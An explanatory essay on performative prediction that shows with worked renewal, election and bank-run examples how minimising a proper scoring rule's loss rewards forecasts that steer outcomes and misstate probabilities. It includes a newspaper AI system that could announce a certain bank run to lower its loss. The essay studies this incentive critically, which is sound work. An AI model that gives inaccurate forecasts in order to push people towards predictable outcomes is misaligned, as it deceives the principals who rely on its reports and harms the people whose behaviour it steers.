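# Why performatively optimal objectives reward steering outcomes rather than forecasting them

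## What makes a prediction performative, and what counts as getting it right?

A performative prediction influences the outcome it is about. A forecast that a bank will fail may well be performative, because some depositors who read it withdraw their money. A forecast of a solar eclipse is not, because publishing it has no effect on the moon's orbit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I apologise" that carries out an act instead of describing one. Economists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s, and machine learning researchers made them a separate field of study in 2020.

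When a forecast influences the outcome it predicts, a forecaster can reduce its error by pushing the world into a state that is easier to forecast. People who pay forecasters for small errors, or train models to make small errors, normally assume that the only way to earn the reward is to describe the world better. Whether steering the outcome counts as good forecasting depends on the standard. Several standards agree when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with eclipses, but differ when it can, as with customers' behavior.

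### One forecast, two policies

Suppose a company sells software by annual subscription and uses a model to estimate each customer's probability of renewing. Account managers use the scores to plan their week. They call customers with high scores and answer their support tickets first, and they let customers with low scores wait. Some of the neglected customers leave.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple formula for a response like this. After the firm acts, the probability of renewal is αp̂ + (1 − α)p, where p is the probability of renewal if the score had no effect, p̂ is the score, and α is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the outcome follows the score. If, for illustration, p = 0.6 and α = 0.4, a score of 0.9 leads to a renewal probability of 0.72, and a score of 0.3 leads to 0.48. Two customers who would otherwise have been equally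 likely to renew end up 24 percentage points apart, and the records could make it look as if the model had found a real difference between them.

Now let the company change its policy and send a discount to customers with low scores, the lower the score the bigger the discount. Say the renewal probability becomes 0.9 − 0.5p̂. A score of 0.4 leads to 0.7, and a score of 0.8 leads to 0.5. The customers and the model are the same as before, but low forecasts now prevent the departures they announce. So a forecast is not self-fulfilling or self-defeating by its nature; it depends on what people do with the number. (The usage is loose. "Self-fulfilling" here means that the outcome moves towards the forecast, and it need not get all the way there.)

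Medicine has examples of both kinds. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that predict hospital readmission with models that predict death. A high readmission score can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, while a high mortality score can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Elections may work like the discount. In another of Chan's formulas, a confident forecast pulls the race back towards even odds because supporters of the likely winner stay at home. Under this formula, publishing a forecast of 0.9 for a candidate whose chance would otherwise have been 0.8 lowers that chance to about 0.61.

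### Can a published forecast be true at all?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote a book on economic forecasting during a stay at Harvard and published it in Austria in 1928. In it he criticized the business-cycle charts of the Harvard Economic Service because he thought an economy was too complex to show regular patterns. His deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", in the translation quoted by Friedman (2014) in *Fortune Tellers*. He compared the forecaster and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each endlessly trying to guess what the other will do. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the modern field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) stress that Morgenstern considered this difficulty fundamental to predicting the social world, but not a problem for predicting natural events.

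This argument shows only that a forecaster who ignores the reaction will be wrong. A forecaster who allows for the reaction might find a prediction that stays correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, showed that under one condition such a prediction always exists.

In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Let the outcome y be a number between 0 and 1, such as a renewal rate, and let R be the response function, so that publishing the forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ). A forecast stays true after publication if it is a fixed point, meaning that R(ŷ) = ŷ. Consider the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ:

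- At ŷ = 0 the gap is zero or positive, because no outcome lies below 0.
- At ŷ = 1 the gap is zero or negative, because no outcome lies above 1.
- If R is continuous, the gap cannot pass from one sign to the other without being zero somewhere, and at that point the forecast is true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a drawing exercise. Any unbroken line drawn inside a square from the left edge to the right edge must touch the square's diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the economists used.

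The discount policy is a good test because it is exactly the sort of reaction Morgenstern had in mind. Solving ŷ = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ gives ŷ = 0.6. If the company forecasts 0.6, it sends moderate discounts, and 60 per cent of the customers renew. This is the only forecast that is still correct after the company reacts to it. Grunberg (1986) restated the result in *Predictability and Reflexivity*: in most cases of self-defeating public prediction, at least one correct prediction exists.

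Continuity is a real restriction, though. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In this stylised example, distancing always keeps cases low, and there are always many cases without it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no forecast is correct. Firms often use similar thresholds. If a company gives a fixed discount only to people who score under 0.5, its response function has a jump at 0.5, and there may be no correct prediction for its model to make.

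Even where a true forecast exists, it can be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, which includes how far the public believes the forecaster. A half-believed forecast has a different fixed point from a fully believed one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, added from general equilibrium theory that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

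There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that number, and the response curve in the example has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The newspaper would be right if it published any of the three, but depositors would presumably have a strong preference among them. The theorem answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility but does little more.

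### Two standards for a deployed model

The economists dealt with a single forecast about an aggregate, while a machine learning model makes a separate forecast for each person. A different model would make different forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out the definitions that most of the field now uses.

Write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. Write z = (x, y) for one data point, where x is what the firm knows about a customer and y is what the customer does. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on that data point. Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the smallest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), a function from the deployed model to the distribution of data that follows.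 The distribution that a particular model causes is its *induced distribution*. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on its own induced distribution:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The symbol E with its subscript means the average over data points z drawn from D(θ). Unlike in ordinary training, the parameters θ appear in both the loss and the distribution. The same model is assumed to always produce the same distribution, whatever the firm deployed before it. This is a fairly strong simplification for customers who remember how a company treated them last year.

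Two standards of success follow. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here "arg min" stands for the set of parameters at which the expression is smallest. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the distribution it has caused, with that distribution held fixed:

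$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The formulas differ only in the data used to evaluate each candidate model. The search for the optimum evaluates each candidate on the data that deploying it would produce, whereas the test for stability evaluates every candidate on the data that the deployed model produced.

Game theory has a counterpart for each. Optimality resembles the position of the leader in a Stackelberg game, where one player moves first, knows how the other will respond, and picks the move whose consequences it likes best. A firm in that position chooses a model partly for what the model will do to the customers. Stability is more like a pair of players who have each settled on a best response to the other. The firm's model is the best one for the data it sees, the data are the population's response to that model, and so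 the firm has no reason to change anything. (The population need not be calculating. D only records what happens.)

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. A firm can collect data under its current model, refit, and see whether another model does better on those data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that to certify an optimum, the firm would have to compare every possible model on the distribution that model would cause, and the data from one deployment do not in general contain that information. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data the firm collects give it no reason to doubt its model, although a model with lower loss may exist.

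Perdomo and colleagues give a small example in which the two standards pick different models. A feature x is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that y = 1 with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and x = +1, the stable model forecasts 62.5 per cent, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts about 66.7 per cent, but the true probability is about 63.3 per cent. The two models agree only when ε is zero.

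### Paying for honesty when the forecast has no influence

Earlier forecasting researchers studied a different question: how to pay a forecaster who might not tell the truth. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on it in a 1956 paper, and McCarthy (1981) described the setting in a letter: somebody pays a weatherman based on his stated probabilities and the actual weather, and wants a payment rule that leads him to report the probabilities he believes. The person who asks for the forecast and acts on it is the *principal*. A payment rule is a *proper scoring rule* if, for a forecast that cannot affect the outcome, reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected payment.

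The best-known case is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability p̂ and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, so the payment is the score with a minus sign. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability q, the expected score and its slope are

$$L(\hat p) = q(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-q)\hat p^2$$

$$\frac{dL}{d\hat p} = 2(\hat p - q)$$

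The slope is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when the forecaster honestly reports p̂ = q. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is the negative of the loss that developers use to train large language models.

The second line of the check treats q as a constant. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly, and Boeken and colleagues quote it: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The assumption is harmless for weather. McCarthy's principal acts on the forecast and gains or loses by it, but carrying an umbrella does not change whether it rains. The software company breaks the assumption because it is the principal, and how it treats its customers changes how many renew.

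When a forecast can affect the outcome, an accurate forecast may not have the lowest expected loss. A forecast is stable if it is the best report for the outcome distribution it causes, and a fixed point if it equals that distribution. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, these are equivalent when the forecaster can report any probability, because the best report for a given distribution is the distribution itself. An optimal forecast, which has the best expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted, need not be a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, the outcome can depend on the forecast in such a way that there is exactly one fixed point, but some inaccurate forecast has a better expected score.

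The subscription company under its first policy, which neglects low scorers, is an example. The only true forecast is 0.6, which leads to a renewal rate of 60 per cent and an expected Brier score of 0.240. A forecast of 0.8 leads to a renewal rate of 68 per cent, so it is twelve percentage points too high, yet its expected Brier score is 0.232, the lowest any forecast can reach here. It scores better than the true forecast despite its error because customers who renew 68 per cent of the time are a little more predictable than those who renew 60 per cent of the time.

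## Why does minimising loss on the distribution a forecast causes reward steering?

Performative risk depends on both how well a model fits the customers and how they behave once it is in use. The false forecast of 0.8 had lower risk because of how customers behaved in response to it, but the company would see only a smaller average error in its records.

### Loss on current data and the effect of moving the data

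Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two effects with an identity. Let φ be the model the company uses now and θ a model it might use instead. Write R(φ, θ) for the expected loss of θ on the data that follow from deploying φ. Then

$$PR(\theta) = R(\phi,\theta) + \big[R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\big]$$

The equation holds for every loss function and every distribution map because R(φ, θ) cancels, and Hardt and colleagues call it a tautology. But it shows that a firm can reduce its loss in two ways. The first is *learning*, which lowers R(φ, θ), the new model's loss on current data. The firm can estimate this loss from records it already has. The second is *steering*, which lowers the bracketed term, the change in loss when the data move from the distribution that φ caused to the one that θ causes. A firm that minimises the sum will accept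 a worse fit to its present customers whenever the bracketed term falls by more than the loss on current data rises.

The subscription company does this. Suppose it currently forecasts 0.6, and 60 per cent of customers renew. If the renewal rate stayed at 60 per cent, a forecast of 0.8 would raise the expected loss from 0.240 to 0.280. But deploying the higher forecast raises the renewal rate to 68 per cent, which takes 0.048 off the loss. This reduction exceeds the 0.040 increase from the worse fit, so the expected loss falls to 0.232.

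Hardt and colleagues call training on historical data *ex-ante optimisation*. They call it *ex-post optimisation* when a firm picks its model using randomised experiments, A/B tests or an explicit model of how people will respond. An A/B test can therefore favour steering, even though it sounds like a neutral way to find the more accurate model. If the company gave half its customers a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, the 0.8 group would have the lower average error. The test would need about 5,500 customers in each half for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. How much a firm can gain this way depends on its power over the people it scores, and Hardt and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gain in terms of that power.

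Not everything in the bracket is necessarily manipulation, because its size depends on the choice of φ. Suppose the company had been forecasting 0.3, so that only 48 per cent renewed, and it now corrects the forecast to the true value of 0.6. Under the identity, 0.024 of the improvement comes from moving the data, although the company has only stopped making a false forecast that drove customers away. Chan raises the related difficulty that if every possible forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster in a strict sense has no choice but to manipulate. Isolating the part of the incentive that conflicts with accuracy requires examining the loss itself.

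### What the Brier score measures besides accuracy

From here on, p is the forecast itself, without the hat, and f(p) is the probability of renewal that it causes, or f for short. With f in place of a fixed probability, the expected Brier loss splits into two terms:

$$L(p) = f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2 = (p-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The *divergence term*, (p − f)², is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. It is zero only if the two are equal. The *entropy term*, f(1 − f), measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is the loss that remains even if the forecast is perfect. It is 0.25 for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome.

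Only the divergence term measures accuracy. When the forecast has no influence on the outcome, f is constant, so the forecaster can't change the entropy term. A weather forecaster in a place with changeable weather gets worse scores than one in a desert but has the same reason to be honest. Once f depends on p, the forecaster can lower the entropy term by making the outcome more predictable, as if it could make the changeable place more like the desert. Boeken and colleagues describe this as manipulation towards easier problems. They also define the two terms for scoring rules in general, so the problem isn't specific to squared error. For the logarithmic score, the entropy term is Shannon's entropy and the divergence term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

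Under this split, 0.0256 of the 0.048 in the A/B example comes from the renewal rate rising towards the forecast of 0.8, which reduces the divergence. The remaining 0.0224 comes from customers becoming more predictable.

Some steering works entirely through the first of these effects. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, start from the usual division of squared error into bias (from a model of the wrong form), variance (from too little data) and noise (from the randomness of individual behavior). Better models and more data help with bias and variance but aren't expected to remove the noise. A platform that can push each user's behavior towards the predicted value, however, will shrink the error whatever its source. In their fictional case, a platform wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurance company. It predicts how much each driver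 will use its app at the wheel a week from now, then spends the week adjusting the notifications it sends until usage matches the predictions. The insurer sees a small error, but the drivers with high predicted risk have become more dangerous, which is bad for the insurer.

That platform controls both the prediction and the notifications, so it can make an honest prediction and then move the driver. The subscription model controls only the forecast, so it can move customers beyond where an honest forecast would leave them only by issuing a false one. At the honest forecast the divergence is already zero, so any further reduction in loss has to come from lowering the entropy term.

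Errors that shrink because a forecast influenced people may grow again when the model is applied to people it has not influenced. If the company applied its forecast of 0.8 to customers who renew 60 per cent of the time whatever their score, the loss would go back up to 0.280. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this sort of problem for an app whose existing users react to its predictions and whose potential users may react too. In their worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

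### The renewal example in full

Under the policy of neglecting low scorers, the response is f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The expected losses for several forecasts are:

| Forecast p | Renewal rate it causes, f | Divergence term | Entropy term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
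| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

As the forecast rises from 0.60, the entropy term falls at a fairly steady rate. The divergence term is a square, so it starts at zero and grows slowly at first. A small exaggeration therefore always lowers the loss here. Beyond 0.80, further exaggeration raises the loss because the divergence term grows faster than the entropy term falls.

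Every forecast strictly between 0.60 and 1 scores better than the honest forecast of 0.60. A forecast of certain renewal scores exactly as well as the honest one, even though 24 per cent of the customers will leave. The best forecast lowers the loss by only 0.008, or about 3 per cent, but the agent gets that improvement by causing eight in every hundred customers to stay who would otherwise have left.

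The logarithmic score produces the same pattern with different numbers. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and the forecast with the best expected score falls to about 0.73, which causes a renewal rate of about 65 per cent.

### The slope at the honest forecast

Calculus gives the incentive at any forecast, without a table. A small change in p affects the loss directly, with f held fixed, and also through its effect on f. Adding the two gives

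$$\frac{dL}{dp} = 2(p-f) + f'(p)\,(1-2p)$$

where f′(p) is the rate at which the outcome responds to the forecast. The term 2(p − f) is the slope from the ordinary proof that the Brier score is proper, and it pulls the forecast towards the truth. The term f′(p)(1 − 2p) is the *steering incentive*. Its factor 1 − 2p is (1 − p)² − p², the difference between the penalty when a customer renews and the penalty when a customer leaves. At a forecast of 0.6 a renewal costs 0.16 and a departure costs 0.36, so the agent does better by 0.20 each time a customer who would have left renews instead.

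At the honest forecast of 0.60, the pull towards the truth is zero and the steering incentive is 0.4 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.08. The minus sign means that loss falls as the forecast rises, so moving from 0.60 to 0.61 reduces loss by roughly 0.0008. At 0.80, the pull towards the truth is 0.24 and the steering incentive is −0.24, so the two cancel and the agent stops there.

An agent making an honest forecast has no incentive to steer the outcome in two cases. The first is when f′ is zero, so a small change in the forecast has no influence. The second is when p is one half, because renewals and departures then incur the same loss and the agent gains nothing by making either more likely. Chan proves that, for this linear response, these are the only exceptions under any strictly proper scoring rule, apart from outcomes that are already certain. For a much wider class of responses, Oesterheld and colleagues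 describe honesty at the optimum as a special case that holds only under exact conditions.

Otherwise the incentive is to push the outcome away from one half. Whether the forecast moves in the same direction depends on the sign of f′. Under the discount policy, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the honest forecast is again 0.6, but the steering incentive there is +0.10, so the agent gains by lowering its forecast. Its best forecast is 0.575, which triggers slightly bigger discounts and a renewal rate of 61.25 per cent. The loss falls only from 0.240 to about 0.239, because lowering the forecast raises the outcome and the growing gap between them soon hurts accuracy. Self-fulfilling forecasts leave far more room for exaggeration that reduces loss, because the outcome follows the forecast and the gap grows more slowly.

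If the outcome follows the forecast closely enough, the best forecast moves all the way to the end of the scale. With the honest forecast held at 0.6, the best forecast reaches 1 as the strength of influence α rises from 0.4 to about 0.44. When α is above one half, the loss curve bends downwards, so the best forecast must lie at one end of the scale. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that performative risk can be concave (curved downwards) even when the underlying loss is strongly curved upwards and the data respond only moderately to the model.

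In the bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the direction of steering has little to do with anybody's welfare. Forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run would each be accurate once published. The entropy term is 0.24 at 60 per cent and 0.09 at the other two, so even a forecaster who publishes only accurate forecasts has a reason to avoid 60 per cent, but no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. If inaccurate forecasts are allowed, the lowest Brier loss on their response curve is 0.054, which the forecaster gets by announcing that a run is certain. The probability of a run is then 94.6 per cent.

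For models with many parameters, the slope becomes a gradient, which splits into the same two parts. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) sets out an algorithm that estimates the standard risk gradient and, separately, the indirect effect through the shift in the data. To estimate the indirect effect, it perturbs the model slightly in both directions, estimates the distribution each version produces, and takes the difference. It then updates the model using both parts, so the update includes the steering incentive by design.

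### One model, two groups of customers

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from optimality with an example that has the same mechanism, the flip of a biased coin. The model forecasts ½ + θx for a feature x that is +1 or −1, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Their introduction describes similar feedback in lending, where a bank charges risky applicants more interest and so makes them more likely to default.

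The stable parameter takes one step to derive. Suppose the firm has deployed θ. On the resulting data, with the distribution held fixed, the best model matches the true probability, so its parameter is μ + εθ. Stability requires this to be the parameter already in use:

$$\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For the optimal parameter, the distribution has to move with θ. Since x² = 1, the loss is the same for both values of x. The divergence term is (θ − μ − εθ)² and the entropy term is ¼ − (μ + εθ)². Adding them and cancelling gives

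$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_{PO} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

One ε in the denominator comes from the feedback, which even an honest forecast has to account for, and the other comes from the entropy term. Perdomo and colleagues assume that ε is less than ½ − μ, which is just enough to keep the optimal forecasts between 0 and 1.

The renewal example is this model with μ = 0.06, ε = 0.4 and x = +1. The stable parameter is 0.1, which gives a forecast of 0.60, and the optimal one is 0.3, which gives a forecast of 0.80. Now suppose x = +1 marks customers who have used the software in the past month, x = −1 marks those who haven't, and the two groups are equally large. If the company scored everybody at 0.5, the groups would renew at 56 and 44 per cent. Under the stable model, they renew at 60 and 40 per cent, as forecast. The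 optimal model forecasts 80 and 20 per cent, but they renew at 68 and 32 per cent.

Half of all customers renew in each case. The optimal model only shifts renewals from the inactive group to the active one, and the error falls because group membership now predicts renewal better. Someone looking at the records afterwards would conclude that recent use is a much stronger sign of loyalty than it was before the company began to act on it.

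Researchers on performative prediction mostly treat the optimum as the goal. Kehrenberg and colleagues call it typically more desirable than a stable point because it achieves the lowest possible risk. The optimum does this by definition, which is a good reason to prefer it if the loss measures everything the firm cares about, but a poor one if the firm chose squared error because it wanted to know how many customers would renew.

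### When the loss is profit

Hardt and colleagues point out that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, and that a powerful firm may steer people towards "more profitable behavior" as well as more predictable behavior. The identity still holds when the loss measures forgone profit, but the split into divergence and entropy no longer applies, and the direction of steering can reverse.

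Suppose each renewal earns the company $100. Expected profit per customer is then 100f(p), which includes no penalty for a false forecast and no reward for a predictable customer. Since f rises with p under the neglect policy, the most profitable score is 1 for everyone. Minimising squared error instead gives the inactive group a score of 0.20, which lowers their renewal rate to 32 per cent, whereas a score of 1 would raise it to 64 per cent.

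(The profit calculation assumes that account managers can give everybody the attention they now give to high scorers. They presumably can't. Kehrenberg and colleagues note a similar simplification in research on school dropout, where models let each pupil's support depend only on that pupil's own score although help for one may mean less help for another.)

The stable point also becomes much less appealing. Holding the data fixed leads to an honest forecast when the loss is squared error, but it can lead to nonsense when the objective is profit. One example is a pricing model that Kehrenberg and colleagues list among the standard test cases, in which average demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Let average demand be 100 − 2θ at price θ, and let the loss be negative revenue. A seller who allows for the response charges $25, sells 50 units and takes in $1,250. A seller who treats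 demand as fixed at those 50 units concludes that a higher price would bring in more, and repeats this reasoning after every increase until the price reaches $50 and nobody buys. Only at $50, where revenue is zero, does this seller see no gain from changing the price, so that is the stable point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without the power to steer to a price taker, which accepts market conditions, and a firm with that power to a price maker. Any competent price setter allows for their own influence, though whether this is also good for customers depends on the objective. But a renewal score is a statement about how likely customers are to renew, whereas a price is not a statement about demand. Account managers who believe a score of 0.8 will expect twelve more renewals per hundred customers than they get.

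## How dishonest does a forecaster become under a proper scoring rule?

In the renewal example, the forecast with the highest expected score overstated the renewal rate by twelve percentage points under the Brier score and by about eight under the logarithmic score. Oesterheld and colleagues studied how far a principal can eliminate this error by choosing a different proper scoring rule. In their model, the forecaster knows exactly how the outcome responds to each forecast and reports whatever has the highest expected score. The principal must choose the scoring rule without knowing that response. A report is honest if it is a fixed point.

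### The curve behind every proper scoring rule

Their proofs rest on a 2007 theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, which describes all proper scoring rules at once. Take a convex function G of the probability, meaning a curve that never bends downwards, and let g be its slope. If the true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)\,(q-p)$$

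Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, and the rule is strictly proper if G has no straight stretches. The right-hand side is the tangent line to G at p, evaluated at q. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, so the tangent that touches the curve at q is the highest there. The forecaster gets that line by reporting q, so honesty maximizes the expected score when q is fixed.

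G(p) is an honest forecaster's expected score when the probability is p, and g(p) is how much higher the score is if the event happens than if it doesn't. For the Brier score, with the sign set so that higher is better, G(p) is −p(1 − p), the negative of the entropy term. Its slope g(p) is 2p − 1, and its curvature g′(p) is 2 everywhere. A forecaster who has reported 0.6 therefore scores 0.2 more if the customer renews than if the customer doesn't.

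A strictly convex curve can't be flat, so some honest forecasts score higher than others. This is enough to prove their first theorem, that under any strictly proper rule an inaccurate forecast can beat the only fixed point. If every forecast came true, then for any probability p\* strictly between 0 and 1, some other forecast would be equally accurate and score higher. If the forecast's influence is slightly weaker, so that the outcome's probability moves only 99 per cent of the way from p\* to the forecast, p\* is the only fixed point. The other forecast is then slightly inaccurate, but it still scores higher than p\* if the weakening is small enough.

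Almost complete influence is a strange case to build a theorem on, and one could dismiss the result as contrived. The second theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Let the outcome respond as f(p) and differentiate the expected score:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S(p,f(p)) = g'(p)\,(f(p)-p) + f'(p)\,g(p)$$

For any proper rule, the two terms are again the pull towards the truth and the steering incentive. As with the Brier score, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the response is flat at that point or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome there. The theorem assumes that the response is drawn at random from a wide family of smooth curves. Such a curve has probability zero of crossing the diagonal exactly where it is flat or where the stake vanishes, so with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report.

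The "wide family" includes only cases where the value and slope of the curve at each point have a bounded joint probability density. This excludes any positive chance that the forecast has no influence, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who thinks that half of all forecasts are like forecasts of eclipses, which don't affect the outcome. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the error is, since a forecaster who is off in the sixth decimal place is still not at a fixed point.

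### How large the error can be

Setting the derivative to zero gives the error of the best report, provided that the report is not at the end of the scale:

$$p - f(p) = \frac{f'(p)\,g(p)}{g'(p)}$$

The error equals the forecast's influence times the forecaster's stake, divided by the rule's curvature. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues get an upper bound of the same form. The influence is then the largest factor by which the response stretches a small change in the forecast, the stake is the length of the gradient of G, and the curvature is the rule's smallest curvature in any direction. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) uses another model, in which a small perturbation of the reporter's payoff competes with the score. The report again moves away from the truth in proportion to the perturbation's gradient and in inverse proportion to the score's curvature.

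For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½). In the renewal example, the influence is 0.4 and the best forecast is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. This equals the twelve-point gap, so the bound is tight there. Dividing the first bound by one minus the influence gives a second bound, on the distance between the best forecast and the fixed point. Here that is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.20, which is exactly the distance between the best forecast of 0.80 and the honest forecast of 0.60, the fixed point.

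A probability forecast is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so a principal who knows only the influence knows that the error of a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score is at most half the influence. With an influence of 0.4, the limit is 20 percentage points. A company whose honest forecast was two thirds would reach that limit, because it would score best by forecasting that every customer will renew, and 80 per cent of them would then do so.

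The logarithmic score limits the error more tightly, to about 0.22 times the influence, or nine percentage points in the same case. It also keeps forecasters from reporting exactly 0 or 1, which the Brier score often makes optimal even when the outcome is uncertain. This matters for forecasts of rare disasters, because a reported probability of zero gives no reason to take precautions. Even so, errors near 0 and 1 remain large under the logarithmic score when measured in odds.

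A forecaster can steer the outcome a long way and still make only a small error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that as the forecast's influence on the probability approaches one, the best report can be almost the full length of the scale away from the only fixed point, which is the honest forecast. They plot a response with a fixed point at 0.8 and a slope of 0.97 below it. A short calculation shows that on this curve a forecast of zero lowers the probability to 2.4 per cent and gives a Brier loss of 0.024, against 0.16 for the honest forecast. The forecast of zero would look accurate to anyone who checked it, but it would have made almost impossible an event that had an 80 per cent chance under the honest forecast.

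### Random responses

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors are when the response isn't chosen to illustrate a point. They mainly used the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. For two outcomes, they used straight-line responses with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the fixed point. The largest error matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of one half, where it reached 25 percentage points. It fell at steeper slopes, because the outcome then follows the forecast so closely that even a forecast of 0 or 1 is nearly right. Fairly large errors also occurred in several places where the slope was small.

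For five outcomes they generated 1,000 random responses. Each one is a table with five columns, and each column is the distribution of outcomes that would follow if the forecaster were certain of one particular outcome. A mixed forecast leads to the corresponding mixture of columns. They drew every column uniformly from all possible distributions, and they dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, they compared the best report with the distribution it caused and with the fixed point:

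| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from report to the distribution it causes | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1, so the typical error is large enough to matter to someone acting on the forecast.

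The strength of the influence predicted the error only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31. The fixed point's distance from even odds was a somewhat better predictor, at 0.41. That fits the formula, in which a forecaster who expects an even split has no stake in the outcome. The bound based on influence alone exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. A bound that also uses the report's distance from even odds came within 0.064 of the error on average, but a principal can apply it only after seeing the report.

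So substantial errors don't require a specially designed response function, but they do require influence, and forecasts have a lot of it in these random tables. The fitted line between influence and error implies an average influence of about 0.56, so changing the forecast by ten points in the most sensitive direction shifts the outcome by 5.6 points. Few published forecasts can affect events that much. If a yes-or-no forecast has an influence of 0.01, the error under the Brier score is at most half a percentage point, which most principals could accept. The simulated forecaster also knows the response exactly, while a real one would have to estimate it, perhaps badly. The mean of 0.100 is specific to this way of drawing tables and shouldn't be used as an estimate for banks, elections or customers.

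### Announcing a bank run

In the bank-run example, if the newspaper publishes probability p, the probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The losses below are a calculation from this function, not results that Oesterheld and colleagues report.

| Published probability of a run | Probability it causes | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
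| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
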